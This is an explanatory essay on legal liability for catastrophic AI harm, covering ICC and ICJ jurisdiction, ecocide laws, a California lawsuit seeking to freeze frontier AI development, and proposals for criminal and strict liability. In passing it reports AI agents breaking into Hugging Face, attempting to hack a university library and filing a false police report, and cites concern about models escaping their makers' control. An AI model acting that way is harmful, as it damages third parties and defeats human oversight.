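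The International Law Commission tried to write something more general. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts the history of the project, which he led in its final years. His predecessor, Julio Barbosa, proposed strict liability for states, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. After the Bhopal gas leak, developing countries also worried about being liable for plants like the one there, which an American multinational had controlled and whose danger India had little means of judging. Barbosa later proposed that the operator be strictly liable and the state be responsible only for its own lack of care. The small country that hosts the invented company's data centre would have the same concern as India, since the people who understand the risk work in California.

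The commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss largely follow that division. They recommend that states ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of transboundary damage, make operators liable without proof of fault, and require them to carry insurance. If that money is not enough, states should make more available. The principles would suit AI quite well, but they are not binding, and the General Assembly only took note of them.

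| Regime | Who pays | Must the victim prove fault? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention | The launching state | Not for damage on the ground or to aircraft | Binding on its members |
| Paris Convention and Brussels supplement | The operator, then its state, then all member states | No | Binding on their members |
| 2006 principles | Mainly the operator | No | Non-binding |
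| Strict liability for cross-border AI harm | Nobody | Not applicable | No treaty exists |

### Could AI borrow one of these models?

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several existing schemes as possible models for AI. One is the no-fault programme for COVID-19 vaccines, which compensated people in poorer countries for serious side effects without making them prove negligence. Tran thinks this approach suits AI because the systems are opaque and many companies may have contributed to a failure. Deciding who should fund it is harder. Governments had good reason to back vaccines during a pandemic, but a public fund for AI accidents could make taxpayers cover the losses while companies keep their profits.

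Tran considers the layered nuclear system a possible answer, since private insurance pays first and public money covers only larger losses. But governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. High insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries, and states without an AI industry might refuse to share the cost of other countries' accidents. Choosing one company to bear the liability is also a problem, because a small firm that adapts somebody else's model may be unable to pay. Tran doubts that the United States and China would cooperate, and proposes no specific treaty.

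Choosing a company is less of a problem for catastrophic risk, because few companies can train frontier models and most are rich. A different weakness of the nuclear precedent is that AI developers have less reason to accept strict liability in exchange for a limit on how much they owe. American companies were reluctant to build reactors until Congress limited their liability in 1957, so both sides gained from the bargain. AI developers have invested enormous sums without such a limit.

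No amount of money could make up for human extinction. If most people died, the three Paris and Brussels tiers would provide less than 40 cents per death (€1.5 billion ÷ 4 billion). Compulsory insurance might still prevent some disasters if insurers refused to cover untested models. But an insurer whose exposure was capped at €700 million would value the executive's 5% risk at no more than €35 million (0.05 × €700 million), which a frontier developer could pay as an ordinary business expense.

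## Who could bring an international case, and what would stop it?

A government can owe reparation and never pay it, because there may be no court with the power to order payment. International courts hear only the cases that states have allowed them to hear. In the invented case, the prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC) could probably establish jurisdiction over the chief executive, but a country suing the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) would probably fail to establish jurisdiction.

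### Territory and citizenship

Article 12 of the Rome Statute requires either that the crime took place on a member state's territory or that the accused is a citizen of a member state. A chief executive who is a citizen of a member state therefore meets this requirement even if they made every decision in California.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is British, and Britain is a member of the International Criminal Court. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are American, and the United States is not a member. To charge an American, a prosecutor would have to rely on where the alleged crime took place. The leading rulings on territorial jurisdiction concern the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar.

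In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Bangladesh is an ICC member, but Myanmar isn't. A panel of ICC judges ruled in September 2018 that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime, or part of an element, takes place in a member state. Deportation involves sending people across a border, so part of the crime happened in Bangladesh even though the soldiers stayed in Myanmar. When another panel authorised an investigation in November 2019, it added that "conduct" can include the consequences of an act, and gave the example of killing, which requires the victim to die.

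The 2018 ruling would help prosecute a crime of endangerment, if one existed, because part of the dangerous work takes place in the data centre. The judges set no minimum for how much of a crime must take place in a country. A defence lawyer would argue that a data centre that did 2% of the computing is too slight a link, and no ruling settles whether it is.

The 2019 reasoning goes further in variant B, because a single death in a member state might be enough to give the court jurisdiction. Nearly two-thirds of the world's states belong to the court, so a disaster that killed 10,000 people in several countries would probably kill someone in a member state. The court could then have jurisdiction even over an American who had trained the model entirely in Texas. The United States has set out to stop this kind of claim over citizens of non-member states.

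None of this solves the lack of a suitable crime. The court would also need custody of the executive, because the Statute requires the accused to be present at trial. The ICC has no police, so it relies on member states, which must arrest the people it wants. The United States has no such duty, and a 2002 American law forbids most cooperation with the court. An executive who stayed in California would be safe, and one who travelled might be too. Tajikistan, then a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025, despite the court's warrant.

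### Who belongs to the court

The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and told the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to join. China voted against the Statute in 1998 and never signed. The two countries with the most frontier AI developers are therefore not members of the court, and neither are India, Russia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. A company could try to avoid the court's territorial jurisdiction by renting chips in the Gulf.

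The court has 125 members, but Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) lists seven that have begun to leave: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan. Withdrawal takes a year. If all seven leave and no country joins, 118 members will remain. Hungary had also decided to leave but reversed its decision, as Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026) notes.

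Some of these departures follow American pressure. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to persuade members to quit the court. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that Chad's foreign minister openly cited a 23 July phone call in which an American official asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. The three Sahel countries had their own complaints and announced their exits in 2025, before the campaign began.

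None of the seven is an obvious place to train a frontier model, so the loss of their territory matters little for AI. The precedent matters more, because a country that hosted the company's data centre and came under similar pressure could also give notice to leave. It would remain bound for a year, and leaving would not release it from obligations it had already incurred, such as cooperating with an investigation that began while it was a member.

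### Adding a crime, and whom it would bind

Any member of the International Criminal Court can propose an amendment to the Rome Statute. If the members cannot reach consensus, adopting it takes the votes of two-thirds of all members, which is 84 out of 125, or 79 if membership falls to 118. Under Article 121, most amendments bind every member once seven-eighths have ratified them.

Changes to the court's list of crimes, however, take effect only for members that accept them, one year after each member does so. The court cannot try a new crime if it was committed by citizens of a member that hasn't accepted the change, or on that member's territory.

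Under this rule, citizenship of a member state would protect the executive from prosecution for a new crime such as ecocide until that state accepted the amendment, even though the same citizenship brings the executive within the court's jurisdiction for the existing crimes. The country hosting the data centre would also have to accept the amendment, and might refuse in order to keep the company there. The text of Article 121 gives no such protection to citizens of non-members. If the host country had accepted the amendment, the court could in principle try an American executive but not a citizen of a member state that had not accepted it. Governments that dislike this result would presumably write an exception into the amendment.

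They did so for aggression, the only crime whose definition they have had to add since 1998. The original Statute named the crime but did not define it. Members agreed on a definition in Kampala in 2010, and the court gained jurisdiction over the crime in July 2018, twenty years after the Statute's adoption. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the court cannot prosecute aggression committed by non-members' citizens or on non-members' territory. *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 49 of the 125 members had ratified the amendments and the court had opened no investigations into the crime.

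In April, Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed a looser rule that would let the court act if either the state where the aggression occurred or the accused's own state had accepted its jurisdiction over the crime. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) describes a split between the court's member states, with some seeing a gap in the law and others wanting to keep the Kampala compromise. At a special session in July, the member states took note of the proposal but did not adopt it, and they will return to it at another session in 2029.

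The crime of aggression is a discouraging precedent for an AI crime, though perhaps not a fair one. It exposes state leaders to prosecution, and those leaders decide whether to ratify it, while a crime of reckless AI development would mostly expose businesspeople. Governments with no frontier developer would have little to lose by accepting an AI crime, but their acceptance would not extend it to the member states that matter, where developers live and build.

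### American sanctions

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the ICC itself on its main sanctions list, having already sanctioned individual officials, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that this blocks the court's American assets and restricts its dealings with Americans. The Treasury issued a 180-day licence for the transactions needed to keep the court running. The State Department wants member countries to use that time to show progress on American concerns, above all the court's claim to jurisdiction over citizens of countries that never joined.

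The licence runs out on 7 April 2027. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the court off from American banks, American technology companies and the use of dollars. The EU could respond with its "blocking statute", which could forbid European firms to comply with the sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the court's judges are suing the American government over the sanctions on them personally.

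On 7 December 2026 the ICC's member states unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states to negotiate with Washington, as van den Berg (2026) reports in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders.

The sanctions would damage an AI case well before any trial. Most of the evidence would be in California, stored on an American company's servers or known to its staff. An engineer who wanted to help the prosecutor would have good reason to consult a lawyer first, because American sanctions can make it an offence to provide services to a listed body. A prosecutor who is struggling to keep paying staff is also unlikely to base the next big case on an untested legal theory about software.

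### Suing a state that has not consented

The ICJ can hear a case against the United States only if the United States has consented in some form. The United States accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 but withdrew that acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua had used it to sue over the contra war. The People's Republic of China has never accepted the court's general jurisdiction. Either country could still agree to a particular case, but a government confident enough to do that would probably have regulated its companies already.

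A state might instead have consented through a clause in a treaty. The United States has old treaties of friendship and commerce with several allies that allow disputes about those treaties to go to the ICJ. But these treaties cover matters such as trade and the treatment of each other's citizens, so a claim about reckless AI development would have to be framed as a dispute over one of those matters.

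The human rights route is slightly more open. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it accepted a procedure that lets other members who have also accepted it complain to the Human Rights Committee. Such a state could argue that allowing the training run violates the right to life. But the committee can offer only mediation and a report, and governments have been very reluctant to use the procedure against one another.

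The country that hosts the data centre may be easier to sue than the United States. Roughly 75 states have accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, often with exceptions, and any of them can usually sue another there. The United States could not block such a case by refusing to take part. But the ICJ will not decide a dispute if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not part of the case. For this reason, in 1995 it declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the seabed off East Timor. A claimant would therefore have to base its case on the host's own carelessness, such as its failure to ask what the chips were for, without requiring the court to rule on US conduct.

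In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried something similar over nuclear weapons, which could also kill most people. It sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed when it sued. The court found that the three states could not have known that the Marshall Islands considered their conduct unlawful. The judges split 8 to 8 in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

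An AI claimant would therefore do well to complain early and in writing. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has since changed its declaration to require six months' notice from claimants, and a training run can finish in that time.

If the ICJ appears to have jurisdiction, it can make a binding interim order within weeks to prevent irreparable harm. In variant A, such an order would be the most valuable thing the court could do. The claimant would have to show a real and imminent risk, so the judges would have to consider the disagreement among experts early in the case, with little time to examine it.

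### Claims on behalf of everyone

In variant B, the countries whose citizens died clearly have standing as injured states. Standing is less clear in variant A, because no one has been harmed.

Some obligations are owed to all states, and any state can object to a breach. The Gambia relied on this principle when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia was not specially affected. The court rejected the objection in 2022 because all parties to the convention share an interest in preventing genocide. The judges held in the climate opinion that duties to protect the climate are also owed to all states. A state that isn't injured can demand that the breach stop, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

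No court has decided whether a duty to prevent catastrophic AI harm would belong in this group. It would be strange if protecting the climate concerned every state but preventing the deaths of most people did not. A claimant state may not need to show this, since a system that might kill most people threatens the state's own population.

Even when a state has standing, the ICJ still needs consent to its jurisdiction. In the East Timor case, the court accepted that the right to self-determination is owed to everyone, but still refused to hear the claim.

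### How a class of students got an opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent because nobody is being sued. The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ any legal question and needs only a majority vote to do so.

The climate opinion grew out of a 2019 environmental law course at the University of the South Pacific. Twenty-seven students wrote to the region's governments, urging them to request an opinion. Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021 and spent eighteen months gathering support. The request had 132 sponsors, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023. Ninety-nine states and thirteen international organisations took part in the proceedings, and the judges delivered their opinion in July 2025.

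On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion and call on states to comply with their obligations. The General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) records China, Britain and France in favour, and the United States and Russia against. According to IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, the American delegate objected that the resolution treated non-binding conclusions as binding. The UN secretary-general is to report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance.

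The vote is useful evidence of what states accept as law, but neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding. The vote also shows that the procedure can do little about a determined opponent. The United States had argued in court for a narrow reading of its duties and rejected the result after it lost.

### A question about AI

No government appears to have proposed asking the ICJ about catastrophic AI risk. A government that wanted to would need to word the question carefully, campaign patiently, as Vanuatu did for the court's climate change opinion, and win a majority in the UN General Assembly.

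The question's wording matters because judges can say what the law requires but cannot settle how dangerous AI is. A sensible question would ask what states must do to prevent advanced AI developed on their territory from seriously harming people in other countries, and what consequences follow from carelessness before any harm occurs. The climate question left out carelessness before harm, so governments can still argue about it. The sponsors could borrow the tone of the climate request, which called climate change a challenge "of civilizational proportions", according to United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024).

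A General Assembly majority is possible even against the most powerful states. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the ICJ whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The World Health Organization had already asked a similar question, but the court refused to answer it because the legality of weapons was outside the organisation's field. The General Assembly's remit is much wider, and the court has never refused one of its requests. A request about AI would run a greater risk of refusal if it came from a specialised UN agency, such as the one for telecommunications.

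Campaigners also risk getting an inconclusive opinion, as happened with nuclear weapons. In 1996 the judges found that using them would generally be illegal, but said they could not decide about extreme cases of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The vote was 7 to 7, and again the president broke the tie. An opinion on AI might conclude that states must take care, without saying whether that duty allows a 5% risk of killing most people. A weak answer could be worse than none, because developers' governments would cite it for years.

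The court would also be slow to answer. It issued its climate opinion 28 months after the request. It can move much faster. In 2004, it gave its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank seven months after the General Assembly asked for it, but that question was narrower, since it concerned one wall with a mapped route.

Any member of the Organization of American States can, on its own, ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to interpret human rights treaties, as Colombia did to obtain the 2017 opinion on cross-border harm. The United States has never accepted the court's binding jurisdiction and would be free to ignore its opinion. Still, a campaign that has one government's support but lacks the money to lobby 130 might reasonably begin there.

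### The veto and countermeasures

The UN Security Council could remove several of these obstacles. It can refer a situation to the ICC wherever it occurred, as it did with Sudan's Darfur region in 2005, and it can order states to act against a threat to peace. It can also enforce the ICJ's judgments. But the United States and China can each veto any such resolution. After Nicaragua won its case in 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

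A country with no court to hear its case can take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the state in breach to push that state to comply. For instance, it might stop honouring a trade agreement that gives the AI company access to its market. The International Law Commission's articles require the country to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it can take urgent measures sooner. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end when the breach does. Lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may also take countermeasures.

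A country can take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, without a judge's permission. But if the duty to prevent harm turns out not to cover AI, that country would itself have broken the law. It would also be confronting a far larger economy. The Netherlands could hurt American AI companies by restricting exports of the machines needed to make advanced chips, but few other countries have comparable leverage.

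Every route to a binding order against the United States requires that it either consent or not use its veto.

| Route | Who can start it | Main obstacles in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| ICC, existing crimes (in force) | A member state, the prosecutor with the judges' permission, or the Security Council | No crime fits; the executive can stay in California; sanctions |
| ICC, a new crime such as ecocide (proposed) | The same | Two-thirds must adopt it; both the host country and the executive's country must accept it; it cannot cover earlier conduct |
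| ICJ case against the United States | Another state | No American consent |
| ICJ case against the data-centre country | A state, if both have accepted jurisdiction | The court cannot rule on American conduct; the duty may not cover AI |
| Complaint to the Human Rights Committee | A state that has accepted the procedure | No binding decision |
| ICJ advisory opinion | A majority of the General Assembly | Not binding; slow; no government appears to have proposed one |
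| Inter-American advisory opinion | One member of the Organization of American States | Not binding on the United States |
| Security Council action | Nine of its 15 members | American and Chinese vetoes |
| Countermeasures | An injured state | Unlawful if there was no breach; American retaliation |

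## Could national courts do what international courts cannot?

National courts could solve the problems of jurisdiction and enforcement that stop most international claims, provided that some national law covers the danger. A judge in San Francisco, for example, does not need the US government's consent to hear a case against a California company, and can make the company hand over its emails and punish it for ignoring an order. Several countries have made ecocide a crime, and in California four campaign groups are trying to stop frontier AI development under a law on business practices.

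### Ecocide in national criminal codes

Belgium's crime of ecocide took effect on 1 September 2026 as Article 94 of a new penal code, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. A person commits it by deliberately carrying out an unlawful act, knowing that it causes serious, widespread and long-term damage to the environment. The chief executive would be harder to prosecute under this definition than under the 2021 proposal for the ICC, because the damage must occur and estimating a 5% chance of it is not the same as knowing that it will happen. The act must generally also break federal law or an international rule that binds the federal government. Since Belgium's regions handle most environmental matters, the crime mainly concerns the North Sea and radioactive waste. A company can be fined up to €1.6 million, which is a small sum for a frontier AI developer.

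The EU's 2024 directive on environmental crime, which member states had to put into national law by 21 May 2026, lists 20 kinds of offence. Many of them require only that the conduct is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to do substantial damage to air, soil or water. Serious negligence is enough for many of them. But the list is closed and deals with things like illegal waste, dangerous chemicals and polluting ships. If the invented company's data centre were in an EU country, a prosecutor could charge the company over toxic leaks from its backup generators, but not over the model.

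The directive also has an aggravated offence for damage on a scale that its preamble compares to ecocide. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention with a similar structure in May 2025.

| Law | Status | Required fault | Is danger without damage enough? | Can companies be punished? | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's Article 94 | In force | Deliberate act and knowledge of the damage | No | Yes | Extends to some acts outside Belgium, if its courts have jurisdiction |
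| EU directive, ordinary offences | Binding on most member states | Intent, or serious negligence for many | Yes, for many | Yes | Acts or damage partly in the member state; its citizens anywhere |
| EU directive, aggravated offence | Binding on most member states | Intent | No | Yes | The same |
| Council of Europe convention | Needs ten ratifications to take effect | Mainly intent | Yes, for some offences; no for the gravest | Yes | Acts on a member's territory and, usually, by its citizens |

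National law decides what counts as intent under the directive, and in Germany that includes dolus eventualis. But Germany's government produced its draft law only in May 2026, and the Left and Green parties want the law to include a separate crime of ecocide. Croatia's government sent parliament a bill that would create such a crime in September. As an EU member, Croatia must meet the directive's minimum standards, including penalties for companies.

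In Latin America, experts from 14 countries launched a model ecocide law on 1 October, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening*. *Making the Necessary Possible* (Lledó, 2026) presents it as a response to accelerating global environmental destruction. The model law is not binding, and each legislature that uses it will decide what level of fault to require, whether creating a danger is enough without actual harm, and whether to cover companies or conduct abroad.

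Some older laws are better suited to punishing risk. Ukraine's criminal code of 2001 defines ecocide to include actions that may cause an environmental disaster, so prosecutors need not wait for one. But the disaster must be environmental, which leaves out a pathogen that infects only people.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block the development of more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) names three of them: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative. The fourth is the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit for the groups.

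The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A plaintiff can "borrow" a breach of almost any other law and sue over it as an unlawful practice. Here the main borrowed law is public nuisance, an old rule against conduct that harms the health or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

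- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in general
- putting advanced models into service when they could cause a catastrophe
- running models that break into other people's computers
- running models that could slip out of their makers' control

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

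This case comes closest to testing liability for catastrophic AI risk before a catastrophe happens. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies knowingly created the danger. But the Unfair Competition Law does not require the plaintiffs to prove anyone's state of mind, and they don't have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. In variant A, similar plaintiffs could use the chief executive's memo as evidence of the danger itself, and the executive's hopes for a good outcome would matter little.

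The plaintiffs also rely on harm that AI systems have already done, so the case is not a pure test. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the July break-in at Hugging Face, then adds an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, but some of the quotations are weak evidence. Sam Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed. Anthropic provided better evidence two days before the complaint, when it warned in an amended share prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

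Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer in court, according to Bot Mutiny, and no judge had ruled on the claims.

### What the plaintiffs would have to overcome

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The companies will probably reply that these groups would be warning people about technology anyway. That reply is strong against an organisation founded to campaign on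 AI safety, but the suit can continue if even one plaintiff qualifies.

Courts can stop a nuisance before it begins, but they usually require evidence that harm is probable. Nobody can show that for an AI catastrophe, and even Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of the risk falls short.

An American pollution case from the 1970s offers a way round this. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, and fibres resembling asbestos had reached the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. In 1975 a federal appeals court required the company to stop, even though it could not find that harm to health was more likely than not, because the possible harm was cancer and the medical concern was reasonable. The court gave the company time to find somewhere on land for the waste, rather than closing the plant at once as the trial judge had done. It was applying a federal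 statute on water pollution "endangering" health. The plaintiffs in San Francisco have no equivalent statute for AI, so they would have to persuade the court to read the same idea into nuisance law.

The companies can also argue that California's legislature has already dealt with catastrophic AI risk in SB 53 and chose disclosure over prohibition. Under the state Supreme Court's case law, a business practice is safe from an unfair competition suit only if a statute clearly permits the practice or bars the claim. SB 53 doesn't clearly permit anyone to train a system that might kill most people. But California judges may decline to decide an unfair competition case that would draw them into complex economic policy, as a case about freezing the state's most valuable industry surely would.

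The order may be the hardest part to obtain. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, considers the evidence of real safety problems substantial but the case for this order much weaker. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another when a new version might be better at biology and worse at chess. A Dutch appeals court faced a comparable problem with the oil company Shell in 2024. It held that the company had a duty to limit its emissions but overturned an order to cut them by 45%, because it could find no agreed figure for how much a single company had to cut, and there is no agreed figure for AI risk either.

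A narrower order is more plausible. The judge could, for instance, forbid the companies from testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet. That would address the conduct for which the plaintiffs have the best evidence, and the companies could comply without shutting down. But the order would do little about the chance that a more capable system escapes control.

Unlike voluntary restraint, a freeze would require all five developers in the case to stop together, so none could use the other four's progress as a reason to continue. Companies outside the case, including those in China, could still carry on. The developers cannot easily arrange a joint stop themselves. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September suit that accuses four of them of unlawfully agreeing to slow down.

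State governments may have better prospects than the non-profits, since an attorney general normally doesn't have to show financial loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November. Eight other states sued in October and want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. According to Claims Journal, Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded to Florida's motion by saying that work on training its strongest models was on hold until more safeguards were in place. He also said that AI policies should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. That is a reasonable point about legislation, but a court can rule only on the defendants before it. A judge could write and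 supervise an oversight requirement much more easily than a freeze on development.

### Prosecutions that start from a death

Florida is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, separate from its civil suit. Prosecutors can point to victims and a record of the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, neither of which exists in variant A.

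National courts would still need a theory of guilt. Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, but the helper must have intended the crime to happen. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* uses two American prosecutions to show the difficulty. Staff at Backpage, a website for prostitution advertisements, edited the ads and coached advertisers on how to get past moderation, and several of its executives went to prison or pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A chatbot that answers a killer's questions as it would answer anyone's seems closer to the FedEx case than to Backpage.

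Florida's prosecutors could instead allege manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for life but no wish to help the gunman. That is closer to the fault at issue with catastrophic risk, but even a conviction would show little about how a court would treat loss of control.

Variant B is more promising for a prosecutor, because California defines murder more broadly than many places. In the leading case, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in their San Francisco flat, and in 2001 the dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway. The dogs had threatened people or got out of control about 30 times before. Knoller knew she was not strong enough to restrain them, but she walked them without muzzles. The state's Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of "engaging in conduct that endangers the life of another", so the prosecution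 did not have to prove that she thought a death highly probable.

The chief executive's memo would easily meet that requirement. The conduct must also be dangerous enough to life, but a 5% chance of death may be enough. California has convicted drunk drivers of murder on this basis since the 1980s, though any single drunken journey is far less than 5% likely to kill someone. If the invented company's systems had been involved in break-ins like those of 2026, these would correspond to the earlier incidents with the dogs. A defence lawyer would reply that nobody needs to walk a dangerous dog without a muzzle, whereas the AI system might have cured diseases.

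Juries have been reluctant to convict manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto, arguing that executives had knowingly left a dangerous fuel tank in place to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for a case against the company. Just Security concludes that much depends on how predictable the specific harm was, and that the unpredictability of AI models arguably protects their makers. But a developer who releases a system knowing that it behaves unpredictably and could kill people has foreseen a risk of death, even if not the specific harm. In the invented case, the executive had put a percentage on that risk.

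### Punishing the company

Homicide charges require a guilty person, or at least a guilty employee whose fault the law can pass on to the company. An AI agent that breaks into a server is neither. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that no existing offence squarely fits the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue.

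The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system like an employee of any company that controls it and benefits from what it does, so that the existing rules on corporate crime would apply. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been, and that courts would have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful behaviour that may be expensive to establish.

Slabe prefers a new offence modelled on a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud and it cannot show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed a system, including for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would bear this burden because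 it has the evidence. A court could fine a convicted company, put it on probation or order it to withdraw the model.

One objection is that this reverses the usual criminal burden of proof. Slabe replies that the state would still have to prove the harm and its connection to the system. He describes the offence as negligence with the burden reversed, and rejects strict criminal liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would make a conviction mean less and might deter useful research.

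A harder question is what "reasonable precautions" means when nobody knows how to make a system safe. The invented company could run every test that exists, still put the risk at 5%, and argue that no developer could have done more. The defence would have to fail, because the reasonable precaution would have been not to build the system. A legislature would do well to write this into the statute. The proposal would also not apply in variant A, since the offence requires harm.

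### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so courts don't have to decide whether its precautions were adequate. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to keeping wild animals. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that they should treat frontier AI development the same way. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

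Courts could take this step without a new statute, but one usual condition is that the activity is not in common use. AI companies would certainly point out that more than a billion people use AI. The better answer is that training a frontier model is a different activity from using a chatbot, and few companies do it, just as few refine petrol even though many people drive cars.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a draft bill. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. Their developers would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had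 acted on its own, or use contracts to shift the cost onto smaller firms. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

This would make a large difference in variant B. The victims would still have to prove that the system caused the deaths, but they would not need the memo or an expert on safety testing. In variant A the bill would impose no liability, because it treats frontier development as ultra-hazardous only once a catastrophe has happened. That is an odd way to define a hazard, though it reassures companies that never cause a catastrophe.

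Slabe finds strict civil liability attractive where the aim is compensation, but notes that it usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as moving nuclear waste. AI's benefits are much broader, so the rule might deter more good work. Weil could reply that a company which keeps the profits from a useful product can also pay for the damage it does. The reply is convincing for accidents a company can afford. The worst accidents would bankrupt the developer long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of liability would be too weak a deterrent, and Anthropic's warning suggests that insurance could not cover the rest.

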